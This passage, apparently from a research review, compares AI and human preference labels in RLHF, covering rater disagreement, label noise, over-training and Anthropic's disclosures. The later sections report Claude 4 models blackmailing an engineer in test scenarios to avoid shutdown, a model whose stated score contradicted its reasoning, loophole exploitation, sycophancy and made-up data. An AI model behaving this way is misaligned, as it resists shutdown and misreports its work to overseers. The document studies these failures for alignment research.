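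The first model's harmlessness score fell during the later stages of its training, although a separate model trained to predict workers' harmfulness ratings showed it becoming steadily less harmful over the same period. The score probably fell because the first model was also becoming more evasive, which the new instructions penalized.

The instruction may not explain the whole change. The company had also switched from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from the labeling firm Surge AI, who might have judged differently even without the instruction.

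### The same long definition for people and models

One remedy is to write instructions detailed enough to settle the hard cases. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tried this for three kinds of harmful conversation. Each category has its own definition, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines.

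Four people and several models applied these definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They labeled whether the user was trying to cause or obtain that kind of harm. The researchers report how often per 1,000 conversations three of the people disagreed among themselves, and how often three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) did.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
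|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, people split on 118 of the 392 conversations and models split on 33. The other differences each come from a few conversations and could easily be due to chance.

Much of the large gap may come from the rule that non-violent crime includes piracy. Three of the four people did not flag a question about how to download a copyrighted movie for free, and the paper reports 100 similar cases. If the three people in the comparison included the one who flagged these cases, they would account for most of the 118 splits. The remaining 18 splits among 292 conversations would be about 62 per 1,000, lower than the models' overall rate.

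Berlin and Swanda also reviewed all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about the user's intent. They found two recurring errors by the human raters:

- People treated the categories as alternatives. If a conversation seemed to belong under financial harm, they didn't also mark it as non-violent crime, although the definition covered it.
- People reacted to alarming content without working through the definition. They flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, for example, and political criticism of public figures.

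The models judged one category at a time, so they could not make the first error. People might also avoid it if they answered a separate question for each category. The researchers think better training would probably reduce the second error, but they consider it too expensive to retrain raters every time a definition changes.

There are reasons to be cautious about concluding that models follow the text more faithfully. Both authors work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells AI security products, and they settled the disputes using a definition their own organization had written. Models can also agree unanimously because they share a misreading, while the majority may be right when three people split two to one.

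Detailed definitions made models much more consistent with each other. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of 1,000 cases when they had a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 of 1,000 when they had the full one. The researchers checked a sample of the remaining disagreements between the strongest models and found that most were ambiguous. Each model had cited a different, real provision of the definition. A person could choose between them only by using a view from outside the definition about how suspicious to be of the user.

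### How differently models read a rule

Models agree far less when the text is broad and the cases are hard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's model spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. The prompts were hard because the researchers had generated them to force a choice between two worthwhile values.

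Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairwise agreement between the models ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. The pairwise rates imply that at least one of the three models disagreed with the others on about 42% of answers, five times as often as among Cisco's three models on non-violent crime.

Claude was sometimes stricter than o3 and sometimes more lenient. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer provided one. Claude judged that leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factual, while o3 found no false statement and passed it. Another answer gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 judged that it needed a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements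 and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes two ways labelers can disagree about a fixed principle. They may disagree about whether it applies to a pair of answers, or agree that it applies but disagree about which answer it favors. A single agreement rate combines the two, although they call for different changes to the principle's wording.

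Models also differ in how literally they read. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean support conversations, including 36 cases in which a client only indirectly described a situation covered by an exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Randomness explains only part of the disagreement, because most of the models gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same request again. When the models wrote out their reasons first, agreement between different companies' models rose from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.64 for Korean rules and from 0.71 to 0.78 for English ones.

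In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models interpreted a rule about minimizing existential risks broadly, but most of them interpreted a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism, sexism and other harm more narrowly. The paper's remedy, borrowed from law, is to give models the rules along with instructions for interpreting them.

### When principles conflict or don't decide

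Even a labeler that understands every principle must use its own judgment when the principles point in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom *discretion*, by analogy with the discretion of judges. They sort pairs of answers into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other.
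- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle about referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

The researchers applied 21 principles to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another human-labeled safety dataset. They used GPT-4o to label which answer, if any, each principle supported. The principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers. On most of the others, they either agreed or supported neither answer.

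When the principles agreed, people chose the other answer in 28.9% of the Anthropic pairs. In the PKU data they did so in 14.4% of pairs when judging overall quality, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The Anthropic workers had never seen the 21 principles, which come from a later project, so they can't have disregarded them. Random mistakes could also produce much of the 28.9%. If a worker is right about 75.5% of the time, as the equal-raters calculation suggested, they will disagree with a correct consensus in about 24.5% of pairs.

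Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the consensus on only 9.3% of the Anthropic pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.6%. But the models could decline to choose, and the researchers left out those pairs, while the human workers always had to choose. GPT-4o's rate was below 1%, which means little because GPT-4o had also decided what the principles favored.

For pairs where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each labeler sided with one principle over another. They turned these counts into a priority score for each principle, using the same formula that relates preference labels to scores in a preference model. The Anthropic workers gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

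Buyl and colleagues compared rankings by the share of pairs of principles that two labelers put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, and unrelated ones score about 50%. Against the Anthropic workers, GPT-4o scored 35%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek 53%. A preference model trained on the workers' own labels scored 14%. On the PKU data, the three general models were closer to people, at 16% to 25%. Asking the PKU raters to judge safety alone instead of overall quality changed their ranking by 32%, more than replacing them with any of the three models did.

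When written principles conflict, an AI labeler can apply each one correctly and still disagree with people about which should take priority. The principles can't settle that disagreement unless they are ranked.

### Rater error or a gap in the rule

Researchers interpret people's departures from a written rule in two ways. Berlin and Swanda mostly treat them as errors. In their approach, people decide what a category should mean and write it down, and a label is correct if it follows the text. One advantage is that anyone with access to the text can inspect and argue about it, which is impossible with a rater's intuition. A revision also takes effect as soon as an AI labeler reads it, and similar cases are more likely to get similar labels. Some departures are also hard to defend as considered opinions. The hate speech definition lists the claim that disabled people are a burden on society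 as an example, yet one of the four raters didn't flag a request for a post arguing almost exactly that.

People may also depart from a rule because it leaves out something they care about, and the Cisco paper contains good evidence for this too. The first version of its harassment definition missed 26 cases, including 17 requests for made-up, defamatory content about named politicians and six with generic targets, such as bullying a child. All four people labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Four people are unlikely to make the same careless mistake 23 times, and it seems reasonable to count a fabricated smear as harassment. Cisco later revised the definition several times, working from conversations on which models disagreed, and the share of harassment cases it missed fell from 65% to 48%. Cisco also concedes in the paper that the hate speech definition doesn't address genocide denial.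 One rater had flagged a request to argue that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated.

But agreement among people doesn't prove the rule wrong. For example, a developer has good reason to overrule crowdworkers who prefer answers with broken web addresses. The piracy cases are harder to classify. The researchers suppose that the raters thought "piracy isn't really crime". If so, the raters may have forgotten the clause, or they may have known it and considered it a mistake.

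If such departures were random, a preference model trained on many labels should average them out and depart from the principles much less often than individual people do. The two preference models that Buyl and colleagues trained departed from the consensus in about 22% of Anthropic pairs, compared with 28.9% for people, and in about 13% of PKU pairs, compared with 14.4% for people. The small drop suggests that many of the human departures followed a pattern. That pattern could be a real preference that the principles omit, but it could also come from GPT-4o consistently misjudging what the principles favor, and the preference models make errors of their own.

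A more direct test would go back to the raters:

1. Raters label a set of conversations or pairs with the full rule in front of them.
2. Some weeks later, they get back the cases where they departed from the rule, mixed with cases where they followed it. Each comes with the relevant clause but not their earlier label.
3. For each case, they answer two questions: whether the clause covers it, and whether it should.
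4. A separate group that has never seen the rule judges the same cases.

Suppose a rater had not flagged a piracy request. If the rater now says the clause covers the request and should cover it, the original label was a slip. If the rater says the clause covers it but shouldn't, the rater objects to the rule. If the rater still thinks the clause doesn't cover it, either the clause is unclear or the rater has misunderstood it. The separate group shows whether an objection is common or peculiar to the raters. Without some cases they had labeled according to the rule mixed in, the raters could guess that the researchers considered every label wrong.

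None of these studies ran such a test. Jafari and colleagues came closest by interviewing the psychiatrists in their study. Buyl and colleagues recommend that preference datasets record the reasons for judgment calls, as courts do. This would make it easier to spot an objection at the time, without bringing the raters back.

The test doesn't show whether an objection is justified. A developer might learn that most people don't think piracy is a crime worth flagging, but keep the clause anyway, perhaps for legal reasons.

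## Human tests of models trained on AI labels

Developers can also check AI labels indirectly by training one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then asking people which model gives better answers. This test measures what developers ultimately care about, and nobody has to decide whose label is right on a particular pair. But it is an imprecise test of the labels, because the quality of a model's answers also depends on its starting point, its training method and a good deal of chance.

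### Anthropic's crowdworker tests

Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind in December 2022. At each turn of a conversation, crowdworkers saw answers from two different models and picked the answer they preferred. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots (copies of the models at different sizes and stages of training).

The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If E(A) and E(B) are two models' scores, then

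P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A)) / 400))

A 100-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. This conversion is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so again only the difference between the two ratings affects that percentage.

The models trained on AI harmlessness labels scored higher on harmlessness than those trained on human labels, and they were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the labeler reasoned before choosing, the resulting model seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

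The procedure as a whole succeeded, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the AI labels. The RLAIF models started from a model trained on rewritten, less harmful answers, while the RLHF models started from one without that training. The human labels came from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, which raters in the final test were told to mark down. The AI labels also covered only harmlessness.

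### Human and AI labels with the same starting model

Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training PaLM 2 Extra-Small once on existing human labels and once on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large. Raters then ranked the answers without ties. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first model won, with the researchers' estimate for answers of equal length in parentheses.

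| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately, because many were equally safe, which made them hard to rank. They called 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Adjusting for length widened the lead slightly. This measure doesn't include helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%, and some of the lead could come from extra caution.

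To choose the final version of each model, Lee and colleagues asked a language model which candidates beat the starting model most often, and looked over a dozen examples themselves. AI preferences therefore had some influence on the RLHF model too, which may have made the two models more alike.

Human labels produced a better model than AI labels in another test. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 10,000 pairs and had crowdworkers compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of the time, the model trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the one trained on human labels 55%. The five-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. GPT-4's labels had matched the crowdworkers' 65% of the time, and the crowdworkers had matched each other 66% of the time, so the agreement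 rates gave no reason to expect that human labels would train a better model.

The choice of raters may explain why the two studies differ. Dubois and colleagues took their training labels and final judgments from the same small pool of crowdworkers, so the model trained on human labels was trained on the preferences of the people who later judged it. Lee and colleagues reused labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, and presumably used different people for the final ratings. A developer who wants to please a particular group may therefore gain more from that group's labels than Lee and colleagues' results suggest.

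Beating the starting model is only weak evidence that AI labels help. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's preference labels raised most models' win rates by more than ten points when the models had first been trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's preference labels brought them little or no further gain. Much of the labels' apparent benefit had come from making up for the weaker GPT-3.5 answers used in the earlier training.

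GPT-4 or Claude judged these results with the same prompt that had produced the training labels, so the study doesn't show what people would have preferred. A stronger teacher can't explain every gain from AI feedback. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the starting model scored the answers during training, and people preferred the trained model's dialogue 66% of the time.

### How labels with many errors can train a good model

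Lee and colleagues' AI labels matched human labels only about 70% of the time on dialogue, yet people liked the resulting models as much as those trained on human labels. This is partly because the human labels also contain mistakes, which caused some of the disagreements. The rest of the explanation depends on what kind of mistakes the AI labeler made.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one truly better answer. In 700 pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and in 300 it is the shorter. Two labelers are each right on 70% of the pairs:

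| Labeler | Right when the better answer is longer | Right when the better answer is shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 700 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 700 |

With the first labeler, the better answer wins 70% of the time in both groups. A preference model that can recognize quality will learn to score the better answer about 0.85 points higher, whatever its length. It will then choose correctly on all 1,000 pairs, even though 300 of its labels were wrong. With the second labeler, the preference model learns that longer is better and gets all 300 of the other pairs wrong, and adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

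Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly support this. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped some of Anthropic's human labels, either at random or by length, so that shorter answers tended to win. They then trained a language model on the labels using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate preference model. The table shows how often the trained model favored the right answer on test pairs.

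| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length reduced accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. The exact figures are uncertain, since accuracy was lower with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%, but the gap between length-based and random flipping is large throughout.

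Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a uniform shift in how strongly labelers rated their preferences barely affected the preference model, presumably because it rarely changed which answer won. It also found that accuracy on safety comparisons held up well under random noise. Errors are dangerous when they follow a feature the trained model can exploit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically, for example, that if labelers favor answers that agree with the user's stated opinion, the learned reward also favors agreement.

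Random errors still make preference models less accurate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that preference models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. They describe the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise, but a model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right only 55% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. The 79% was the worst of 16 results, though, and most were above 90%. As the example would suggest, the models' predictions drifted toward 50% instead of reversing.

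Accuracy can also hide a weaker training signal. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 16% of the labels halved one preference model's average score gap between the two answers, and swapping 33% halved another's. When half of the labels were swapped, which left no real preference to learn, the scores followed answer length more closely than before. Preference models may rely on superficial features when the labels give them little else to learn.

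*AlpacaFarm* gives a reason not to rely on averaging to remove label noise. It also tested a deliberately noisy set of AI labels, made by combining 13 different labelers and flipping a quarter of the choices at random. The model trained on these labels won only 43% of its comparisons, no better than the starting model. Some of the 13 labelers may have been worse than GPT-4, but 10,000 pairs were evidently too few to average out that much noise.

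### Over-training

A preference model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for too long starts to exploit its flaws. Bai and colleagues saw this in their RLAIF models. Some became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

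Checking individual labels is unlikely to catch this problem. In a single pair, a labeler could reasonably prefer the warmer of two refusals. The phrase becomes absurd only when it appears in nearly every answer, and a rater who sees only one conversation can't tell that it does.

Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by limiting how confident the labels could be when the labeler reasoned first. Without a limit, the trained models gave more extreme answers. Keeping the probabilities between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the final range of 40% to 60% helped more. Such labels train the preference model toward small score gaps, so extreme answers earn less additional reward. The researchers judged these improvements by reading answers, not by a controlled human test.

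Training on human labels doesn't prevent over-training. Dubois and colleagues found that as they pushed models toward higher scores from a preference model trained on human labels, crowdworkers liked the answers more up to a point and then less. There was no such decline with GPT-4's labels, but GPT-4 was also the judge in that experiment. If its labels had a consistent bias, it would have kept giving higher scores to models that exploited that bias. Developers need human judges, or at least a different AI judge, to find out when to stop training.

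People can miss a bias they share with the AI labeler. When Dubois and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average answer length rose from 278 characters to 570. Their crowdworkers and AI labelers both preferred longer answers, so some of the improvement in win rates may have come from length alone.

### Do better labels make better models?

If agreement with human labels is a useful measure, labels that agree more should train better models. Lee and colleagues tested this with two sets of AI labels for summaries. Labels from their plainest prompt matched human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning matched 78.0%. Raters preferred the model trained on the second set 59% of the time, or about 55% after adjusting for length.

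That is a surprisingly large effect for a difference of 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two models and that the result may not generalize. The preference model behind the winning model also matched fewer held-out human labels (74.2%) than the one behind the losing model (77.9%), so a developer who relied on that check would have picked the worse model.

Another of their results points to a much weaker link. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, but people still preferred the model trained on them to the starting model 68% of the time. People preferred the model trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. After adjusting for length, both rates were 59%.

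The random-error example suggests a reason. The small labeler often chose an answer by its position, and averaging over both orders turns many of those choices into weak preferences unrelated to content. These labels lower the agreement rate but introduce little systematic error into the preference model. A labeler with a higher agreement rate but a consistent bias toward some kind of answer could do more harm.

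### What human raters can miss

Models that behave differently can get similar ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on Anthropic's published constitution and another on a constitution drawn from the suggestions and votes of about 1,000 American adults. Everything else in training was the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. The two constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas.

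Raters compared the two new models and an existing Claude model, making 500 comparisons for each pair. The new models were only 2 Elo points apart on helpfulness. They were 22 points apart on the other measure, which means people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. That measure appears as "harmfulness" in the paper's table but "harmlessness" in its text, so it isn't clear which model did better on it.

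The researchers describe the 22-point gap as only just statistically significant, but even that seems too strong. With 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 4.4 percentage points, or 30 Elo points. Comparisons with the third model narrow the margin to around 25 points, which is still larger than the gap.

Detecting a small preference takes a large test. A true preference of 55% takes about 800 comparisons to detect with reasonable reliability, and one of 52% takes about 5,000. Lee and colleagues used about 2,000 prompts across all of their human tests, so their near-even results can rule out a large advantage for human labels but not a small one. Some recent tests are much smaller. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compared two ways of adapting answers to a user. Three volunteers judged 96 single-turn pairs and favored the new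 method 56.3% of the time. The margin of error is nearly nine points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

Results can also depend on whether raters score answers separately or rank them against each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI, and that the choice of method strongly affected which trained models came out ahead. Lee and colleagues measured harmlessness with separate ratings and helpfulness with rankings, so the larger advantage for AI labels on harmlessness may be partly due to the difference in method.

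Other tests did find differences between the two models in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. Raters in open-ended conversations might never raise such a topic. To find out whether a principle affected a model, developers need to give raters prompts where that principle would change the answer.

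## What developers disclose about human checking

Most of the studies described so far used public data. The labels used to train commercial models are often private, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish about how people check them. Anthropic has described parts of its practice several times since 2022, and these descriptions give some idea of how the human share of the work has changed.

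### Human roles in the 2022 method

In the abstract of their December 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues called the list of principles "the only human oversight". That is roughly true of the harmlessness labels, but people did much more in the overall process.

| Job | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing principles | Researchers | – |
| Writing worked examples | Researchers | – |
| Writing prompts for the labeled data | Nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts and all of the helpfulness prompts | The remaining harmful prompts |
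| Labeling helpfulness | Crowdworkers | – |
| Labeling harmlessness | – | AI labeler |
| Reviewing the AI labels | No review reported | – |
| Testing the finished models | Crowdworkers | A model trained on human harmfulness ratings |

Crowdworkers also influenced the harmlessness training indirectly, because their helpfulness labels were used to train the model that criticized and rewrote harmful answers. The same model was also the labeler in the experiments with written reasoning. To check whether the rewriting worked, the researchers scored the new answers with preference models trained only on human labels.

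They also read samples of the output themselves and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the rewritten answers were better. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. After three rounds, the answer was a sensible refusal that suggested trying food banks. The fourth critique was that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the next version left out the fact that theft is illegal.

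The paper doesn't report a similar reading of the harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues tested possible labelers on pairs that researchers had ranked, and crowdworkers later compared the finished models, but neither check covered the labels used in training. People wrote only about 14% of the 1.28 million prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

Bai and colleagues warned that if developers need less human feedback, they can more easily release systems that people have not "thoroughly tested and observed", and that such systems could fail in unforeseen ways. People who label answers have to read them and may notice an odd habit that no instruction mentions, but an AI labeler's probabilities would not reveal it. The researchers also noted that fewer people would have to do the unpleasant work of provoking models into harmful behavior, which they considered a benefit.

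The developers cut human input to an extreme to test whether the method could work, but they didn't recommend removing people altogether. They noted that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both standards, and said their long-term goal was to make human supervision more effective.

### A batch rule for human labels

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University kept human labels for both standards. Researchers reviewed at least 10% of each batch, and the team required at least 90% agreement on the reviewed labels.

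The labeling scheme probably made disagreements easier to trace. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only one marked safe. Because these judgments are separate, a reviewer can see which one looks wrong. Workers can also mark both answers unsafe, which solves the problem of the burglary pair that Yeh and colleagues found in Anthropic's data.

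The 90% requirement is demanding, and Anthropic's April 2022 labels, which had about 63% agreement with researchers, would have failed it. More detailed categories may explain part of the difference. The review method could matter too, because someone who judges whether a finished label is acceptable will probably agree with it more often than someone who labels the same pair from scratch.

A developer could apply the same rule to AI labels. Reviewing 10% of the 182,831 harmlessness labels in Anthropic's 2022 experiment would have meant checking about 18,300 comparisons. Crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons when they tested the finished models, so a review of that size was feasible.

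### Character training with self-ranking

By 2024, Anthropic was using AI labels for more than harmlessness. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes how the company trained traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into Claude 3:

1. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude generated messages to which a trait was relevant, such as questions about values.
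3. Claude generated several answers to each message with the traits in its prompt.
4. Claude ranked its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

People no longer wrote the prompts or supplied any labels for this part of training. Anthropic says it works "without the need for human interaction or feedback", but also calls writing and adjusting the traits "a relatively hands-on process", in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior.

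This checks the trait's effect and may not reveal errors in the rankings. If a trait about expressing disagreement made Claude argue with nearly everyone, researchers would notice quickly and could reword the trait. But if Claude's rankings were wrong only for messages about, say, religious customs, researchers would have to try such messages to find out. The post doesn't give the researchers' qualifications or the number of answers they read, and it doesn't mention anyone ranking a sample of the same answers by hand.

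The newsletter Big Technology gives a different account, in which Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the answers that show the desired traits, then trains the model on them. Anthropic's own description is the better source for Claude 3. Both accounts could still be accurate if they cover different stages or models, since a developer can train a model on human-written examples before using AI rankings.

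### The people behind the 2026 constitution

Anthropic discloses much more about who writes its principles than about who checks the labels. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names its main writers, describes what each contributed, and thanks dozens of colleagues and 16 outside commenters, including a bishop and a priest. Bai and colleagues hoped in 2022 that a larger group would refine the principles, and this is a step in that direction. Several Claude models also gave feedback on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text.

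Labels are probably harder to check against the new document than against the short principles of 2022. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and concede that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". One of their examples of a strict rule is that Claude should always recommend professional help when it discusses emotional topics. A reviewer could check a label against that rule in seconds by looking for the recommendation.

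Askell and colleagues argue against training a model to follow such a rule even when it doesn't serve the person, because the model might learn to protect itself instead of caring about the user. A reviewer who follows their approach has to decide whether the particular person would benefit from the recommendation. Careful reviewers can easily disagree about that, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did about disclaimers.

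The constitution gives very high priority to human oversight, by which it means that Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct or stop it. This has no bearing on how many labels people review. Anthropic also promises to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from the constitution, for example in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The company could keep that promise without publishing anything about its labels.

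### Human preference data in recent models

People still supply some preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage doesn't specify whether the workers judge helpfulness, harmlessness or both, or whether Anthropic uses their choices to train the model or to check AI labels.

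It is also weak evidence of current practice, because the wording is old and Anthropic may have changed what the workers do without updating it. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the same sentence about the Claude 4 models.

The index scores developers on whether they disclose specific facts. Anthropic got credit for naming its general methods of acquiring data, including human annotation and generation by models. It told Stanford CRFM that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, but withheld further details as proprietary. It gave the same reason for not disclosing the main sources of its synthetic data or what that data was for.

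Anthropic also got no credit for disclosing the instructions it gives people who generate data. It had published instructions in its earlier work on human feedback, but Stanford CRFM couldn't tell whether they were still in use. These questions cover sources, instructions, working conditions and purposes, so Anthropic could have received full marks on them without disclosing how often AI labels match human ones.

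Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was "standard chat-based RLHF data". The term "RLHF" suggests human preferences, but the researchers don't say how much of the data was labeled by humans and how much by AI.

Little public information is available about later models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

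### A preference model that judged badly

Kutasov and colleagues report one case in which a preference model gave poor guidance. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes seriously misbehaved, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To correct this, the researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts that another model had screened to exclude misconduct. The rate of misconduct in tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

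They also tried choosing the transcripts by their preference model's scores, which worked even worse. They believe the preference model was "not well calibrated" for this kind of situation. Most of the alignment data came from ordinary chats, so the preference model may have seen few examples of a model acting on its own with access to a company's email. People could have checked for the problem directly by ranking a sample of the transcripts and comparing their rankings with the scores.

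The researchers got much better results by improving the training answers. In their most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted and revised the users' messages, wrote an answer to each, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. The misconduct rate was about 1% with the final rewrite and 19% without it.

The researchers describe six steps, none of which is a human review of individual answers, although they may well have read samples while refining the data. They judged each version of the data mainly by how the trained model behaved in tests. This check needs tests that differ from the training data. When they trained on scenarios close to the test, misconduct on the test fell, but a broader set of automated audits showed no such improvement. They warn that such training can make problems harder to detect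 without removing them.

Kutasov and colleagues list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the remaining problems. So at least as of May 2026, Anthropic's researchers did not assume that rewards would match the written principles.

### Reviewing behavior during and after training

Most of the human review that Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 5 concerns the model's behavior rather than the labeling of its training answers. For the final phase of reinforcement learning, tools built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarized about 1.5 million training episodes. Researchers read these summaries along with underlying transcripts. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined noteworthy claims.

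Those 400 are about one in 3,750 episodes, but this is not the share of preference labels that people check. The reviewers were looking for surprising behavior, such as exploiting loopholes in a task. They might notice a bad reward that produced strange behavior, but would probably miss one that made the model slightly too cautious or too flattering.

They found fairly rare mismatches between Claude's reasoning and its answers, mostly involving estimates. In one training task, Claude had to score how likely a piece of software was to compile. Its reasoning repeatedly settled on 0.85, but it gave a score of 0.82 without explanation. If an AI labeler did the same with preference labels, someone who reviewed only the reasoning would approve a label that the reasoning didn't support.

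Models have also taken over much of the testing that crowdworkers did in 2022. In the main behavioral audit of Claude Opus 5, people wrote most of the roughly 1,600 scenarios, but other Claude models ran about 3,200 sessions based on them, and Claude Mythos 5 scored the results. One score measures how far Opus 5's behavior departs from the constitution. If both models misread a passage of the constitution in the same way, this score would not reveal the error.

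Experts also checked the model by reading hundreds of transcripts. Staff and outside customers tried early versions, and both groups complained of overconfident claims and made-up data. Staff also noticed a condescending tone, which the audit detected too. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback did not match its measurements.

Before publishing the alignment assessment, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The review found no misrepresentations but concluded that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic then revised the draft. This review is a useful check on the report's accuracy, but it doesn't test the preference labels.

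### Withheld, unmentioned or not done

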